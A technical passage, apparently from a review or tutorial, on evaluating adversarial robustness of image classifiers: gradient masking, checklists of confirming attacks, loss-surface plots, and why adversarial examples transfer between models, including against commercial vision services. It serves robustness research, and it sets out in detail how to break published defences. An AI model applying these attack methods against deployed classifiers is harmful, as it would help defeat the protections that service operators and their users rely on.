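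The masking was uneven across images. Tramèr and colleagues took 500 images and searched for up to 100 mutually perpendicular perturbations that were partly aligned with the gradient and fooled the trained network. At budgets of 10/256 and 16/256, they found none for about 80% of the images and at least 90 for most of the rest. A plot around a single image could therefore have suggested either that there were many such perturbations or that there were none.

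The pattern had an exception on MNIST. In 2017 tests, one FGSM-trained network misclassified 3.7% of the FGSM examples made from its own gradients, 17.1% when a random step came first, and 29.3% of the most effective set transferred from another network. A second FGSM-trained network, which randomly dropped input pixels during training, misclassified 11.6%, 11.1% and 8.9% on the same three tests, so it showed no masking. The random first step also stopped being a useful test once it was part of training. A network trained on such examples classified over 90% of them correctly, but only 18.0% of those made with 20 steps of PGD.

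The paper's remedy, ensemble adversarial training, adds examples made on other, fixed networks, so the network in training can't weaken those examples by distorting its own gradient. The worst error on transferred examples fell from 40.8% to 34.0% for Inception v3, and taking two gradient steps again worked better than starting with a random step. Direct attacks with several steps worked about as well as before, so the gradient had become more useful but the network had not become robust. Stronger surrogates soon reduced the gain against transferred examples too. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) used examples from a network trained on multi-step attacks to cut the accuracy of an ensemble-trained Inception v3 from 66.6% to 47.1%.

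### Warning signs

Some attacks should be stronger than others, and in 2018 Athalye and colleagues listed five violations of this order as signs of masked gradients. A one-step attack may beat one with many steps, or an attacker who doesn't know the model may beat one who does. A larger budget may not raise the success rate, and an attack with no limit may still fail on some images. Random sampling within the budget may also find adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.

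Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, and found that seven depended on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partly. They also warned that the five signs might not cover every case of masking, but other researchers began to treat the absence of all five as proof that a model doesn't mask its gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) criticises this habit because some masked models don't show the signs.

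Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) expanded the signs into a long checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They call its items neither necessary nor sufficient, and note that some of the strongest defences known at the time didn't satisfy them all. A sign is best treated as evidence of a fault in the attack. If transferred examples fool the classifier more often than PGD does, the accuracy measured under PGD is too high by at least the share of images that only the transferred examples fooled, and the evaluator has to find out why.

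### The confirming attacks

The attacks below cover the common ways in which a first attack can fail. Most come from the checklist of Carlini and colleagues.

| Change to the attack | How to run it | Result that casts doubt on the first attack |
|---|---|---|
| More steps | Double the number until the success rate stops rising | The rate is still rising |
| Step-size search | Try a grid of step sizes and step counts | Another setting does much better |
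| Random restarts | Start from at least 10 random points and keep the best result for each image | Some images fall only from certain starts |
| Random first step | Spend half the budget on random signs, then take one gradient step | It beats two gradient steps |
| Gradient-free attack | Estimate slopes from the model's outputs, or search using only its labels | It fools the model on images that PGD couldn't |
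| Transferred examples | Use an undefended copy of the model and an adversarially trained one as surrogates | They beat the direct attack |
| Larger budgets | Raise $\varepsilon$ until accuracy reaches chance | Accuracy levels off early, or rises |
| Random search | Sample a few hundred thousand points around each of about 100 images | It finds an error that PGD missed |

Carlini and colleagues say that direct attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet at 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though an attack on one defence needed a million. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) gives a numerical test of convergence. The test records the best loss reached so far at each step and calculates what share of the total improvement came in the last ten steps. If the share is 1% or more, the attack needs more steps or larger ones. One defence tested in the paper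 had 48% accuracy against the 10 steps of PGD in its original evaluation, and 0% against 100 steps.

The PGD code in the four most-used attack libraries had a fault that matters when the loss rises and then falls. It returned the last point it reached, even if an earlier point had already fooled the model. This happened on 23% of images in the original evaluation of a defence called k-winners-take-all. The remedy is to save the best point from the whole run.

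Larger budgets are a good test because the right answer is known in advance. A budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any picture grey, so accuracy has to fall to chance by that point. In 2021, Pintor and colleagues ran two standard attacks with no limit on the budget against six published robust models, using ten images for each. Both attacks failed on at least two of the ten images for every model, and they concluded that the published evaluations were unreliable. The failures show that the attacks can get stuck, but finding out how wrong the accuracies at 8/255 are would take a better attack at that budget.

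For some of the confirming attacks, success is much stronger evidence than failure. Random search is the clearest case, because random directions seldom lead to a nearby error in any network. Gradient-free attacks are slow, sometimes needing more than 100,000 runs of the model per image, and according to Carlini and colleagues they do badly against models with built-in randomness. The success of a transfer attack depends on the surrogate, the network used to make the adversarial examples. Pintor and colleagues attacked a defence that compresses each picture as a JPEG file before classifying it. Examples made on the undefended network left the defended model's accuracy at 74%, but an attack that approximated the gradient of the compression step reduced it to about 1%.

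Different attacks may fool the model on different images, so Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an image as fooled if any attack succeeds on it. Attacks should also be compared image by image, because PGD might have a success rate 10 points higher than a gradient-free attack and still fail on 5% of the images where the gradient-free attack succeeds, and those images are the ones to plot.

A fixed list also leaves out attacks designed for a particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-evaluates thirteen defences by studying each one's paper and code for possible weak points, writing a loss that gradient steps can increase, and revising that loss after each failed attack. Pintor and colleagues report that all thirteen defences appeared after the 2019 checklist and that their original evaluations overestimated their robustness. They add that a model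 which triggers none of their indicators may still fail against a stronger attack.

AutoAttack has since become the standard test, and papers from 2025 and 2026 still report it, including Pan's work on catastrophic overfitting. It is much stronger than PGD with default settings, but it isn't adapted to any particular defence. In 2021, two of its component attacks left the k-winners-take-all defence with 35% and 28% accuracy. Pintor and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 9% by averaging the gradient over 2,000 nearby points and taking more steps.

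### Rough surfaces with different outcomes

Kannan and colleagues proposed adversarial logit pairing in 2018. It adds a penalty to the training loss for any difference between a network's logits on a clean image and on an attacked copy. They reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under attacks that could change each pixel by up to 16/255, compared with 3.9% for adversarial training on a mixture of clean and attacked images. The attacks were targeted, meaning each aimed for one chosen wrong class, and took at most 10 steps of at most 2/255 each. Ten such steps cover at most 20/255, so they cannot move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other, a distance of 32/255.

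Later that year, Engstrom and colleagues drew loss surfaces around test images for the released model. Some were lower and bumpier near the clean image than those of an ordinary network, which suggested that PGD would need more steps but might still succeed. Raising the number of steps from 20 to 100 in the defence's own evaluation code cut accuracy considerably. With up to 1,000 steps of their own PGD, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the chosen wrong class 98.6% of the time. An attack that accepted any wrong class reduced accuracy to 0.1%. Plots of loss against step number showed that the attack progressed more slowly than on an ordinary network, but it eventually caused a misclassification.

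Kannan and colleagues acknowledged this result but replied that the figures in their paper came from different, unreleased models. The 0.6% therefore applies to the released model. It casts doubt on the original 27.9%, especially since that figure was measured with ten-step attacks, but nobody in this exchange ran the longer attack on the unreleased models.

Mosbach and colleagues tested more of these methods in 2018, on models they trained themselves. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of two randomly chosen clean images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. For each of the three methods, some of the trained models had loss surfaces with many local peaks when plotted over two random sign directions. They then searched over step sizes and step counts for the attack, and ran the best setting from up to 10,000 random starts. The table gives accuracies on 1,000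 MNIST images with a budget of 0.3. SPSA is the gradient-free attack.

| MNIST model, 2018 | PGD, 40 steps of 0.01 (%) | SPSA (%) | PGD, 200 steps of about 0.2 (%) | Same, 10,000 restarts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6 | 54.1 | 39.0 | 5.0 |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4 | 44.8 | 29.1 | 4.1 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0 | 94.4 | 93.8 | 88.9 |
| Adversarial training | 95.2 | 92.9 | 92.7 | 88.0 |

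Both methods could distort the loss surface, but accuracy under attack fell from 70.6% to 5.0% for logit squeezing and stayed at 88.9% for adversarial logit pairing. Adversarial training kept 88.0%, a difference within the margin of error for 1,000 images. Mosbach and colleagues left open whether adversarial logit pairing adds robustness to adversarial training or only makes adversarial examples harder to find.

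The results for adversarial logit pairing also varied between datasets. On CIFAR-10, with a large budget of 16/255, its accuracy fell from 23.6% to 10.7% in 2018, while that of adversarial training fell from 16.0% to 6.7%. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the accuracy of a model released by Kannan and colleagues fell from 31.8% to 3.6%. A rough loss surface is therefore a good reason to try stronger attacks, but it doesn't show how much robustness will remain.

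Restarts accounted for much of the stronger attacks' success. Mosbach and colleagues drew histograms of the final loss from 10,000 starts on single images, and for some images only a few starts reached a loss high enough to guarantee misclassification. If one start in 1,000 succeeds, ten restarts would miss the error 99% of the time. Carlini and colleagues suggest ten restarts, which is a sensible minimum for an ordinary loss surface but far too few for one where so few starts succeed.

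In the table, SPSA beat default PGD on all four models, which would suggest masking in all of them by the rule of Athalye and colleagues. But the gap was 16 to 18 points for the two models that later collapsed, and about 2 points for the two that held. Once Mosbach and colleagues had tuned the step size, PGD beat SPSA on every model. A small gap is therefore a reason to tune the gradient-based attack before treating the gap as a sign of masking.

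### Surfaces before and after averaging

The "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence, which Zhang and colleagues evaluated in 2024, makes noisy copies of the input at several resolutions and reads class scores from several layers of the network. To combine the scores, a rule called CrossMax subtracts the highest score in each layer, then the highest remaining score for each class, and keeps the third-highest result per class. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the defence had 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100.

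Averaging over many runs removed the large spikes from this defence's loss surface, but a deep local minimum appeared even when the random draw was fixed. The plots therefore suggested that an attacker could average away the noise but would still face the local minimum.

Zhang and colleagues tested both in 2024. PGD with 500 steps lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 54.0%. They then replaced CrossMax with a plain average of the scores, attacked that simplified model, and transferred the examples to the original, which lowered accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging the gradient over random draws lowered it to 27.5%, and using more steps, up to 100 draws per step, and a different loss lowered it to 11.3%. Combining this attack with a second one, image by image, gave final accuracies of 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100, measured on 100 test images each.

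The loss surfaces correctly indicated that plain gradient steps would work poorly, but they could not show that CrossMax was part of the cause. Removing CrossMax lowered accuracy by 21 points, while the first round of averaging lowered it by 5, though these amounts might have been different if averaging had come first. Removing one component at a time and repeating the attack is a more direct way to find what hinders it than studying the shape of the loss surface.

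Zhang and colleagues also checked the original attack on a model with known weaknesses. They retrained the last layer of the defended network so that every image had a differently classified neighbour within the budget. A sound attack should find all of these neighbours, but the original one found only 60%. This check measures the attack's failures directly, so it is useful when a plot is hard to interpret.

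The original case for the defence also relied on pictures of its perturbations, which often resembled the attack's target class. Robust networks tend to have this property, but this network had it with an accuracy of about 11% under attack.

### Smooth surfaces offered as reassurance

*DRIFT*, a defence from 2025, puts one of four small learned filters, chosen at random on each run, in front of an ImageNet classifier. Training makes the gradients through different filters diverge, so an attacker who averages them should get no consistent direction. As evidence that the gradients aren't masked, the paper plots the defence's loss surface over two random directions, where the loss varies by only about 0.00005 within ±3/255.

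Because both directions have length 1, even the corners of the plot are only a Euclidean distance of 0.017 from the clean image. An attack that changes every pixel value of a 224 by 224 colour photograph by 4/255, the paper's main budget, moves it a distance of 6.1, about 370 times as far.

One can work out how flat such a plot should look from the gradient norms in the same paper, whose median is 1.67 for a network called ViT-B/16. Such a photograph has 150,528 pixel values, so the typical slope along a random unit direction is

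$$\frac{1.67}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.0043.$$

The plot is 6/255 wide, so a linear loss would typically change by $0.0043 \times 6/255 \approx 0.0001$ from one edge to the other. The variation in the paper's plot is about half that. Tiny steps in random directions are enough to explain the flatness, whether or not the defence works.

The same norm implies a very different curve along the gradient sign. If the gradient entries are roughly Gaussian, $\|g\|_1$ is about 516, and a linear loss would rise by $516 \times 4/255 \approx 8.1$ at the edge of the budget. With 1,000 classes, a loss of 6.9 is enough to guarantee an error. The real loss may level off long before that, or peak and fall, but the plot can't show either because it doesn't include this direction.

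With the scale corrected, the loss would still look flat. If each direction moved a typical pixel by the full displacement, the loss at 3/255 would typically change by only $1.67 \times 3/255 \approx 0.02$. The plot also uses a single image and averages over 128 draws, so it doesn't show how much the loss varies between images or between filters. A more useful figure would plot the loss along the sign of the averaged gradient, to well beyond 4/255, for many images.

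The paper's second check compares the computed gradient with slopes measured from small changes in the loss. It uses ten random unit directions per image and finds a median mismatch of 0.005 to 0.008, which the paper treats as small. But the typical slope in such a direction is only 0.0043, so the error is as large as the slope being checked. Measuring slopes along the gradient itself, where they should be about 1.67, would be a much better test.

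The attack results in *DRIFT* are more informative than either check. For ViT-B/16 at 4/255, accuracy was 57.6% when the attacker averaged 5 random draws per step, 44.4% with 10 and 38.6% with 20. At 8/255 it fell from 37.5% to 18.5%. Accuracy was still falling at 20 draws, so these figures are upper limits on the defence's robustness. The paper's main adaptive tests use 5 draws, far fewer than the 128 used for the smooth surface. If the choice of filter is the only source of randomness, an attacker could run all four filters and average their gradients exactly, with less computation than 5 draws, but *DRIFT* doesn't report this attack.

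Some of the main figures also come from a weaker attack. One version computes gradients as if each filter left the image unchanged, a technique meant for components without a usable derivative. These filters have one, so the replacement discards information. ViT-B/16 kept 64.2% accuracy under this version and 56.7% under the attack that used the real gradients. *DRIFT* used a broad set of attacks, including AutoAttack and a gradient-free search, but that doesn't make up for averaging too few draws in each.

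A smooth surface can be misleading even without an error of scale. In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) trained CIFAR-10 networks on one-step adversarial examples with a large random start and label smoothing, which lowers the training target for the true class below 100%. Their strongest setting lowered it to 25% and gave each of the other classes about 8%. Accuracy under 20 steps of PGD rose from 0% without label smoothing to about 75% with it, but they judged this apparent robustness to be false.

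They argue that label smoothing flattens the loss near the training images and leaves adversarial examples farther out. The inequality behind their derivation fails when a network is much more confident than its smoothed target, but the jump in PGD accuracy doesn't depend on the derivation. Feature Scatter uses label smoothing and lost much of its accuracy under AutoAttack in Gomes's test, but they say it generally passes the tests of Athalye and colleagues.

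## What one model's slope can and cannot say about transfer

A loss plot shows how one classifier responds to changes to a clean image, but transfer depends on how a second classifier responds to the same changes. To a first approximation, the steepness of the first classifier's loss does not affect how the second one responds.

### The target's loss to first order

Let $\hat g$ be the surrogate's loss gradient at the clean image and $g$ the target's. An FGSM example made on the surrogate moves pixel $i$ by $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat g_i)$. Close to the clean image the target's loss is nearly linear, so it rises by

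$$\Delta L \approx \varepsilon \sum_i \mathrm{sign}(\hat g_i)\, g_i.$$

This rise is $\varepsilon$ times the inner product of the surrogate's gradient signs with the target's gradient $g$, so it does not depend on the size of the surrogate's gradient. A white-box attack, which uses the target's own signs, would raise the loss by $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$. The transferred step achieves between −100% and 100% of that amount.

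In a simple example, an image has four pixels, the attack has a budget of 0.1 per pixel, and the target's loss has gradient (4, −3, 2, 1). A white-box step raises that loss by 0.1 × (4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 1.0. The table compares two surrogates.

| | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (10, 9, 8, −7) | (0.4, −0.3, 0.2, −0.1) |
| Signs | (+, +, +, −) | (+, −, +, −) |
| Rise in the surrogate's own loss | 0.1 × 34 = 3.4 | 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.10 |
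| Rise in the target's loss | 0.1 × (4 − 3 + 2 − 1) = 0.2 | 0.1 × (4 + 3 + 2 − 1) = 0.8 |
| Share of the white-box rise | 20% | 80% |

A's example raises A's own loss 34 times as much as B's example raises B's, but it raises the target's loss only a quarter as much as B's example does. A's slope has the opposite sign from the target's at the second and fourth pixels, which account for 40% of the target's total slope. B's slope has the opposite sign only at the fourth, which accounts for 10%.

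Rescaling a two-class surrogate's scores can change its slope without changing the adversarial example. Multiplying the earlier logistic model's scores by ten cut its slope from 7.3 to about $10^{-10}$ but left the sign of every gradient component the same. Unless the gradient underflows to zero, both versions therefore produce the same FGSM example, which has the same effect on any target. With more classes, rescaling changes how much each wrong class contributes to the gradient, so some signs may flip.

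Real surrogates differ in much more than slope, and those other differences also affect transfer. Adversarially trained networks usually have far shallower loss curves than ordinary ones. *The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) used both kinds as surrogates for a ten-step attack. On ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255, examples from an adversarially trained network fooled four ordinary targets 76.0% of the time on average, compared with 44.0% for examples from an ordinary ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the order was reversed, with two adversarially trained surrogates reaching 29.1% and 24.9% and an ordinary ResNet-18 reaching 83.9%. (These rates include images that the targets would have misclassified anyway.) Always choosing the steeper surrogate, or always the shallower one, would therefore have given the worse result on one of the two datasets.

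### Why weak agreement can be enough

Suppose the surrogate's gradient has the same sign as the target's gradient $g$ at 55% of the pixels, and the chance of agreement does not depend on the size of $g$ at a pixel. The agreeing pixels add $0.55\,\varepsilon\|g\|_1$ to the target's loss and the others subtract $0.45\,\varepsilon\|g\|_1$, so the loss rises by 10% of the white-box amount.

Along random sign directions, as shown earlier, the change averages zero with a standard deviation of $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$. For a roughly Gaussian gradient, the transferred step is

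$$\frac{0.1\,\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2} \approx 0.1\sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}}$$

standard deviations above that average. This is 4.4 for a 32 by 32 colour image and about 31 for a 224 by 224 one. At any single pixel the surrogate does little better than a coin flip, but the small advantages add up over thousands of pixels.

Whether 10% is enough to fool the target depends on how far the attacker's budget exceeds the white-box step that changes the label. If the loss is close to linear and a white-box step of 0.5/255 is enough, a transferred step with a 10% share needs 5/255, which is within the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Against a more robust target that needs a white-box step of 4/255, a transferred step from the same surrogate would need 40/255, which is over that budget.

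In practice, the signs of two models' gradients may agree more often at the pixels that matter most. If the paired gradient entries behave like correlated Gaussian variables, the share of the white-box rise equals the cosine $\rho$ between the two gradients, and the signs agree at a fraction $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$ of the pixels. A 10% share then requires the signs to agree at only 53% of pixels.

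### Gradient size, alignment and variance

Demontis and colleagues derived a similar formula for a budget on Euclidean length. The attacker then moves a distance $\varepsilon$ along the surrogate's raw gradient, and the target's loss rises by

$$\Delta L \approx \varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g \cdot g}{\|\hat g\|_2} = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_2\,\cos(\hat g, g).$$

Transfer depends on the size of the target's gradient, $\|g\|_2$, and on gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's and the target's gradients at the same image. For FGSM, the share of the white-box rise in the four-pixel example is the exact counterpart of this cosine.

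They added a third quantity that doesn't come from the formula, the variance of the surrogate's loss over different training sets drawn from the same source. If retraining the surrogate on fresh data moves the peaks of its loss, an example at one of those peaks may depend on quirks of the original training set.

In tests published in 2019, the researchers trained classifiers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. The surrogates and targets had separate training sets of 5,900 digits, and they repeated the tests on ten random splits. They used several learning algorithms, including logistic regression, support vector machines and small neural networks. For each algorithm they trained a complex version and a simpler one, mostly by changing the strength of regularisation, a penalty that discourages complicated solutions.

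For each algorithm open to gradient attacks, the simpler model had smaller gradients and was harder to fool directly. Surrogate models whose loss varied more between training sets produced examples that transferred less well. When the gradients of the surrogate and target were more closely aligned, the perturbations made on the two models were more similar, and the ratio of transferred errors to white-box errors was higher. Both correlations were statistically significant. The main findings also held for software that detects malicious Android apps, where the attacker could add at most 30 features to each app.

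Demontis and colleagues' earlier warning against comparing gradient sizes between learning algorithms also applies to loss variance. Their complex logistic classifier had the largest gradients of any model but wasn't the easiest to fool. The cosine doesn't have this problem, so it can be used to rank different kinds of surrogates against one target. But it measures only relative success, because even a perfectly aligned surrogate may fail against a target with a small gradient.

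One kind of target in these tests, the random forest, had no usable gradient. It classifies an image with many decision trees, which compare single pixels with fixed thresholds. Its output is constant between thresholds, so the first-order formula predicts that a small change will have no effect. Yet examples made on most of the other models fooled the forests even with small perturbation budgets. In one tree, raising a single pixel above 0.002 was enough to change the classification from 9 to 8, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The forests were much harder to fool on the malware data, where the attack changed only a few features.

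The neural networks in these experiments had two small hidden layers, so later work on larger models is more relevant to photographs. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) tested commercial vision services from Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. These services don't reveal their gradients, so the researchers studied gradient size on a local VGG-16 that classified faces by gender. Adversarial examples fooled this network more often when its gradient at those examples was larger, regardless of which surrogate and attack had produced them. The researchers interpret this as support for Demontis and colleagues.

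The support is weaker than it looks, because Mao and colleagues measured the gradient at the adversarial example, while Demontis and colleagues measured it at the clean image. The gradient of the cross-entropy grows as a model becomes more wrong, as it did in the logistic example, so a large gradient at the adversarial example may be a result of successful transfer. It also can't be measured until the adversarial example exists, so it can't be used to predict transfer in advance.

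Alignment at the clean image also describes only the start of a multi-step attack. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) tracked the gradients of ten pairs of VGG-19 networks during an attack. After the first few steps, the surrogate's and target's gradients grew less and less alike, partly because the surrogate soon becomes very wrong about the image while the target is less affected, so their losses weight the classes differently. When they used the target's class probabilities to calculate the surrogate's gradient, transfer improved, especially in the early steps.

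Jiang and Chen also measured alignment at the clean image to explain why randomly resizing the image at each attack step helps some surrogates and harms others. For adversarially trained surrogates, the results were consistent in direction but didn't establish an effect for each surrogate–target pair. Jiang and Chen consider the measurement consistent with their explanation but not direct support for it.

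### Perpendicular gradients, neighbouring boundaries

In 2016, Liu and colleagues measured how closely the gradients of their five ImageNet networks aligned on 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. The average cosine was 0.03 or 0.04 between pairs of ResNets, 0.02 between VGG-16 and each of the others, and 0.01 between GoogLeNet and each ResNet. The gradients were nearly perpendicular, but all ten averages were positive, and small positive values can be enough for transfer if the perturbation is large.

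The size of the perturbation did strongly affect transfer. When the root-mean-square change was between 1.2 and 1.6 grey levels out of 255, examples from an iterative attack always fooled the network they were made on but fooled the others on at most 16% of images. At about 23 grey levels, the same kind of attack fooled the other networks on 61% to 95% of images. Random noise of that size fooled them on 14% to 33%, so some of the apparent transfer is due to noise alone.

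Transfer rates can differ by direction even though the cosine is the same both ways. One-step examples made on ResNet-152 fooled GoogLeNet on 88% of images, while examples made on GoogLeNet fooled ResNet-152 on 75%. GoogLeNet also made more mistakes on noisy images, so it was probably the more fragile target.

The networks' decision boundaries lay close together on the plane around the anemone fish image. For every network, the region with the correct label was narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction. A step backwards along the gradient at first lowers VGG-16's loss, but even that step reached the boundary sooner than a random one.

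The two findings are compatible because a gradient describes the loss at a single point, while the boundary lies some distance away. The networks may differ in the fine detail of their loss around an image but share its larger shape. In the plane, for example, VGG-16 misclassified the fish in a small hole inside the region it classified correctly, and the other four networks had no such hole. An adversarial example from the hole would fool only VGG-16. On VGG-16's loss curve, a hole like this could appear as an early peak, which might look like evidence of a strong attack.

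These maps cover one photograph, but Tramèr and colleagues, in "The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples" (2017), measured the distance between models' boundaries over a whole test set. They drew a line from each MNIST digit in an adversarial direction and recorded where each of two networks changed its label. The first network's boundary was on average a Euclidean distance of 1.64 from the digit, and the two boundaries were only 0.32 apart. When the second network had undergone adversarial training, the gap was 0.63. In that case, reaching the first boundary and crossing the gap took a distance of about 2.3, less than half the budget of 5. For most pairs of models, the boundaries were also closer to each other than to the digit when the line ran in a random direction or towards a digit of another class. The main exception was the adversarial direction computed on a support vector machine,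 where the gaps were much larger.

More recent adversarial training protects far better against transferred examples. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, tested LGV, a strong transfer attack, on ImageNet. Its success rate was 87.39% on an undefended target but 2.17% on a network with an adversarial-training defence from 2020.

Tramèr and colleagues also counted how many independent adversarial directions two models share. At most $1/\alpha^2$ mutually perpendicular unit vectors can each have a cosine of $\alpha$ with the gradient (or as many as there are pixels, if that number is smaller), so a search that accepts weaker alignment with the gradient can find more adversarial directions. On a small fully connected MNIST network, they found an average of 44 perpendicular perturbations per digit that fooled the network, and 25 of them also fooled a second one. If all 44 were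 equally aligned with the gradient, each would have a cosine of at most about 0.15 with it.

Random mixtures of these directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%, so the directions spanned a continuous region of errors. Two convolutional networks, the type more commonly used for images, shared a much smaller region. The method found 15 directions per digit on the first convolutional network, but only about two transferred to the second.

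### Vulnerable models that share no examples

Two models can both be accurate but fragile without sharing adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues built a case in which this happens. They first trained a linear model and a quadratic one to tell 3s from 7s. Both were more than 98% accurate, and over 60% of the adversarial examples made on one fooled the other.

They then added a mark to two pixels at the centre of each digit. The two pixels had the same sign in a 7 and opposite signs in a 3. A linear model can't use this pattern, because neither pixel is informative by itself. A quadratic model can multiply the two values and tell the digits apart by the sign of the product. After retraining, small changes spread over the digit still fooled the linear model, and flipping the sign of the two pixels' product fooled the quadratic model. Each change fooled only one model, so an attacker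 had to combine them to fool both.

The dataset is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues left open whether any real dataset behaves this way. Still, it shows that fragility does not always imply transfer. Two steep loss curves, one for each model along its own gradient, would show that both models are fragile but not whether they depend on the same pixels.

*A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos, 2018) gives an even simpler case. Two straight boundaries can separate the same two groups of points at different angles. The shortest path across one boundary may then run parallel to the other and never cross it.

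They also proved that all linear classifiers that label a given training set correctly share an adversarial direction, which is perpendicular to the boundary that stays as far as possible from the training points. However, the surrogate's gradient may point elsewhere, and the distance needed along the shared direction may exceed the budget. For some two-layer networks, they constructed adversarial directions that also work on linear classifiers, but their directions for linear classifiers don't necessarily work on the networks.

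### Adding other models to the plot

The missing information comes from drawing other models on the same axes. Compute the gradient-sign direction $\hat s$ once, on the surrogate, and plot

$$f_j(a) = L_j(x + a\,\hat s,\; y)$$

for the surrogate and for several held-out models $j$, which play no part in choosing $\hat s$. The slope of $f_j$ at the origin is $\sum_i \mathrm{sign}(\hat g_i)\, g_{j,i}$, the quantity that determines transfer to first order. The rest of the curve includes the curvature that the formula leaves out.

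Each held-out model needs two reference curves, one along its own gradient-sign direction and one along random sign directions. Dividing the model's slope along $\hat s$ by its slope along its own gradient signs gives the fraction of the white-box loss increase that $\hat s$ achieves. The random curves show how much the loss would rise under an arbitrary perturbation of the same size.

The random curves matter because random perturbations can also transfer, as Mao and colleagues found when they tested commercial services. With a budget of 0.1, they drew random sign vectors until one fooled the surrogate or they had tried 1,000. These images caused errors on 16.5% to 39.1% of attempts, depending on the service. Across all the attack settings in the main experiment, the average was only 6% to 23%. A transfer rate of 20% at this budget would therefore be poor evidence that the surrogate's gradient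 had helped.

Models with different score scales need the corrections described earlier. Jiang and Chen note that the choice of images can change a success rate by several percentage points, so it is best to use only images that all the models classify correctly before the attack.

How much of this one can draw for the real target depends on access.

| Access to the target | What one can plot |
|---|---|
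| Parameters | Loss and margin along $\hat s$, random directions and the target's own gradient signs |
| Probabilities for every class | Loss and margin along $\hat s$ and random directions, with the slope estimated from small steps |
| Predicted label only | The displacements at which the label is wrong |
| No queries | Nothing for the target, only curves for stand-ins |

Querying the target at displacement $\varepsilon$ already measures transfer for that image, so the curve mainly helps explain the result. Commercial services often provide less than the table suggests. The services that Mao and colleagues tested returned several labels with confidence scores, and their label lists didn't match the surrogate's classes. The researchers had to match the labels by hand and choose a confidence threshold for each service. Such outputs don't give a cross-entropy for the original class.

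Without queries to the target, held-out models have to stand in for it, and they may resemble the surrogate more than the target does. Public ImageNet networks share most of their training images, and many share design features. An attack's success rate on the held-out models can be very different from its success rate on the target if the target has a defence they lack. Djilani and colleagues found that LGV's success rate was near 87% against undefended networks but about 2% against a defended target. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark of transfer attacks, also finds that results on ordinarily trained models don't always correlate with results on defended ones.

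The surrogate's training also matters. Djilani and colleagues found that using robust surrogates raised success rates against robust targets by an average of 6.49 percentage points. A useful set of stand-ins therefore includes ordinary and adversarially trained networks, several architectures and, if possible, models trained on different data. None of them should be the surrogate under another name. This mistake is easy to make on CIFAR-10, where the same published networks often serve as both surrogates and targets, so Jiang and Chen's released code stops if it finds an overlap.

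Each stand-in model should have its own curve, because an average could hide a defended model on which the attack fails. Adding more images doesn't make up for having few models. Jiang and Chen found that random resizing lowered the success of attacks from one robust surrogate by 6 to 19 percentage points across four targets. Resampling the images gave a margin of error of about 2 to 3 points for each target. Resampling the targets gave a margin of about 5 points around the average drop of 12, and that margin applies only to targets similar to the four tested.

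## Do surrogates with smoother loss transfer better

An attacker who can't query the target can still choose the surrogate. The steepness of a surrogate's loss is a poor guide for that choice. Several studies have proposed smoothness as a better guide, which the loss plot also shows.

The argument for smoother surrogates starts from Liu and colleagues' maps, where networks shared the large-scale shape of the loss around an image but differed in fine detail. An iterative attack climbs the surrogate's local slope, so on a rough surrogate it may stop at a bump that the target doesn't have. A smooth surrogate has few such bumps, so the attack mostly follows the slope that both networks share.

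The bumps needn't be tall. Suppose the surrogate's loss along some line is

$$f(a) = 0.1\,a + 0.02\,\sin(2\pi a),$$

where $a$ is the displacement in grey levels of 1/255. The first term is a slope shared with the target, and the second is a ripple that only the surrogate has. Over 8 grey levels the shared term raises the loss by 0.8, while the ripple never changes it by more than 0.02. But the ripple's own slope reaches $0.02 \times 2\pi \approx 0.13$, which is more than 0.1, so the curve has a local peak in every grey level. An attack with tiny steps would stop at the first one. PGD with steps of 2/255 could jump over the peaks, but at about a fifth of the points on the line the gradient would point backwards.

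### Smoothing the loss without retraining

Wu and Zhu (2020), in *Towards Understanding and Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, tested this argument on ImageNet networks without changing the networks' weights. They smoothed the surrogate's loss by averaging it over noisy copies of the image:

$$L_\sigma(x, y) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\left[L(x + \sigma\xi,\, y)\right],$$

where each entry of $\xi$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The gradient of this smoothed loss is the average of the gradients at the noisy copies. The best noise level, $\sigma$, was about 15 grey levels, as large as the attack's whole budget of 15/255.

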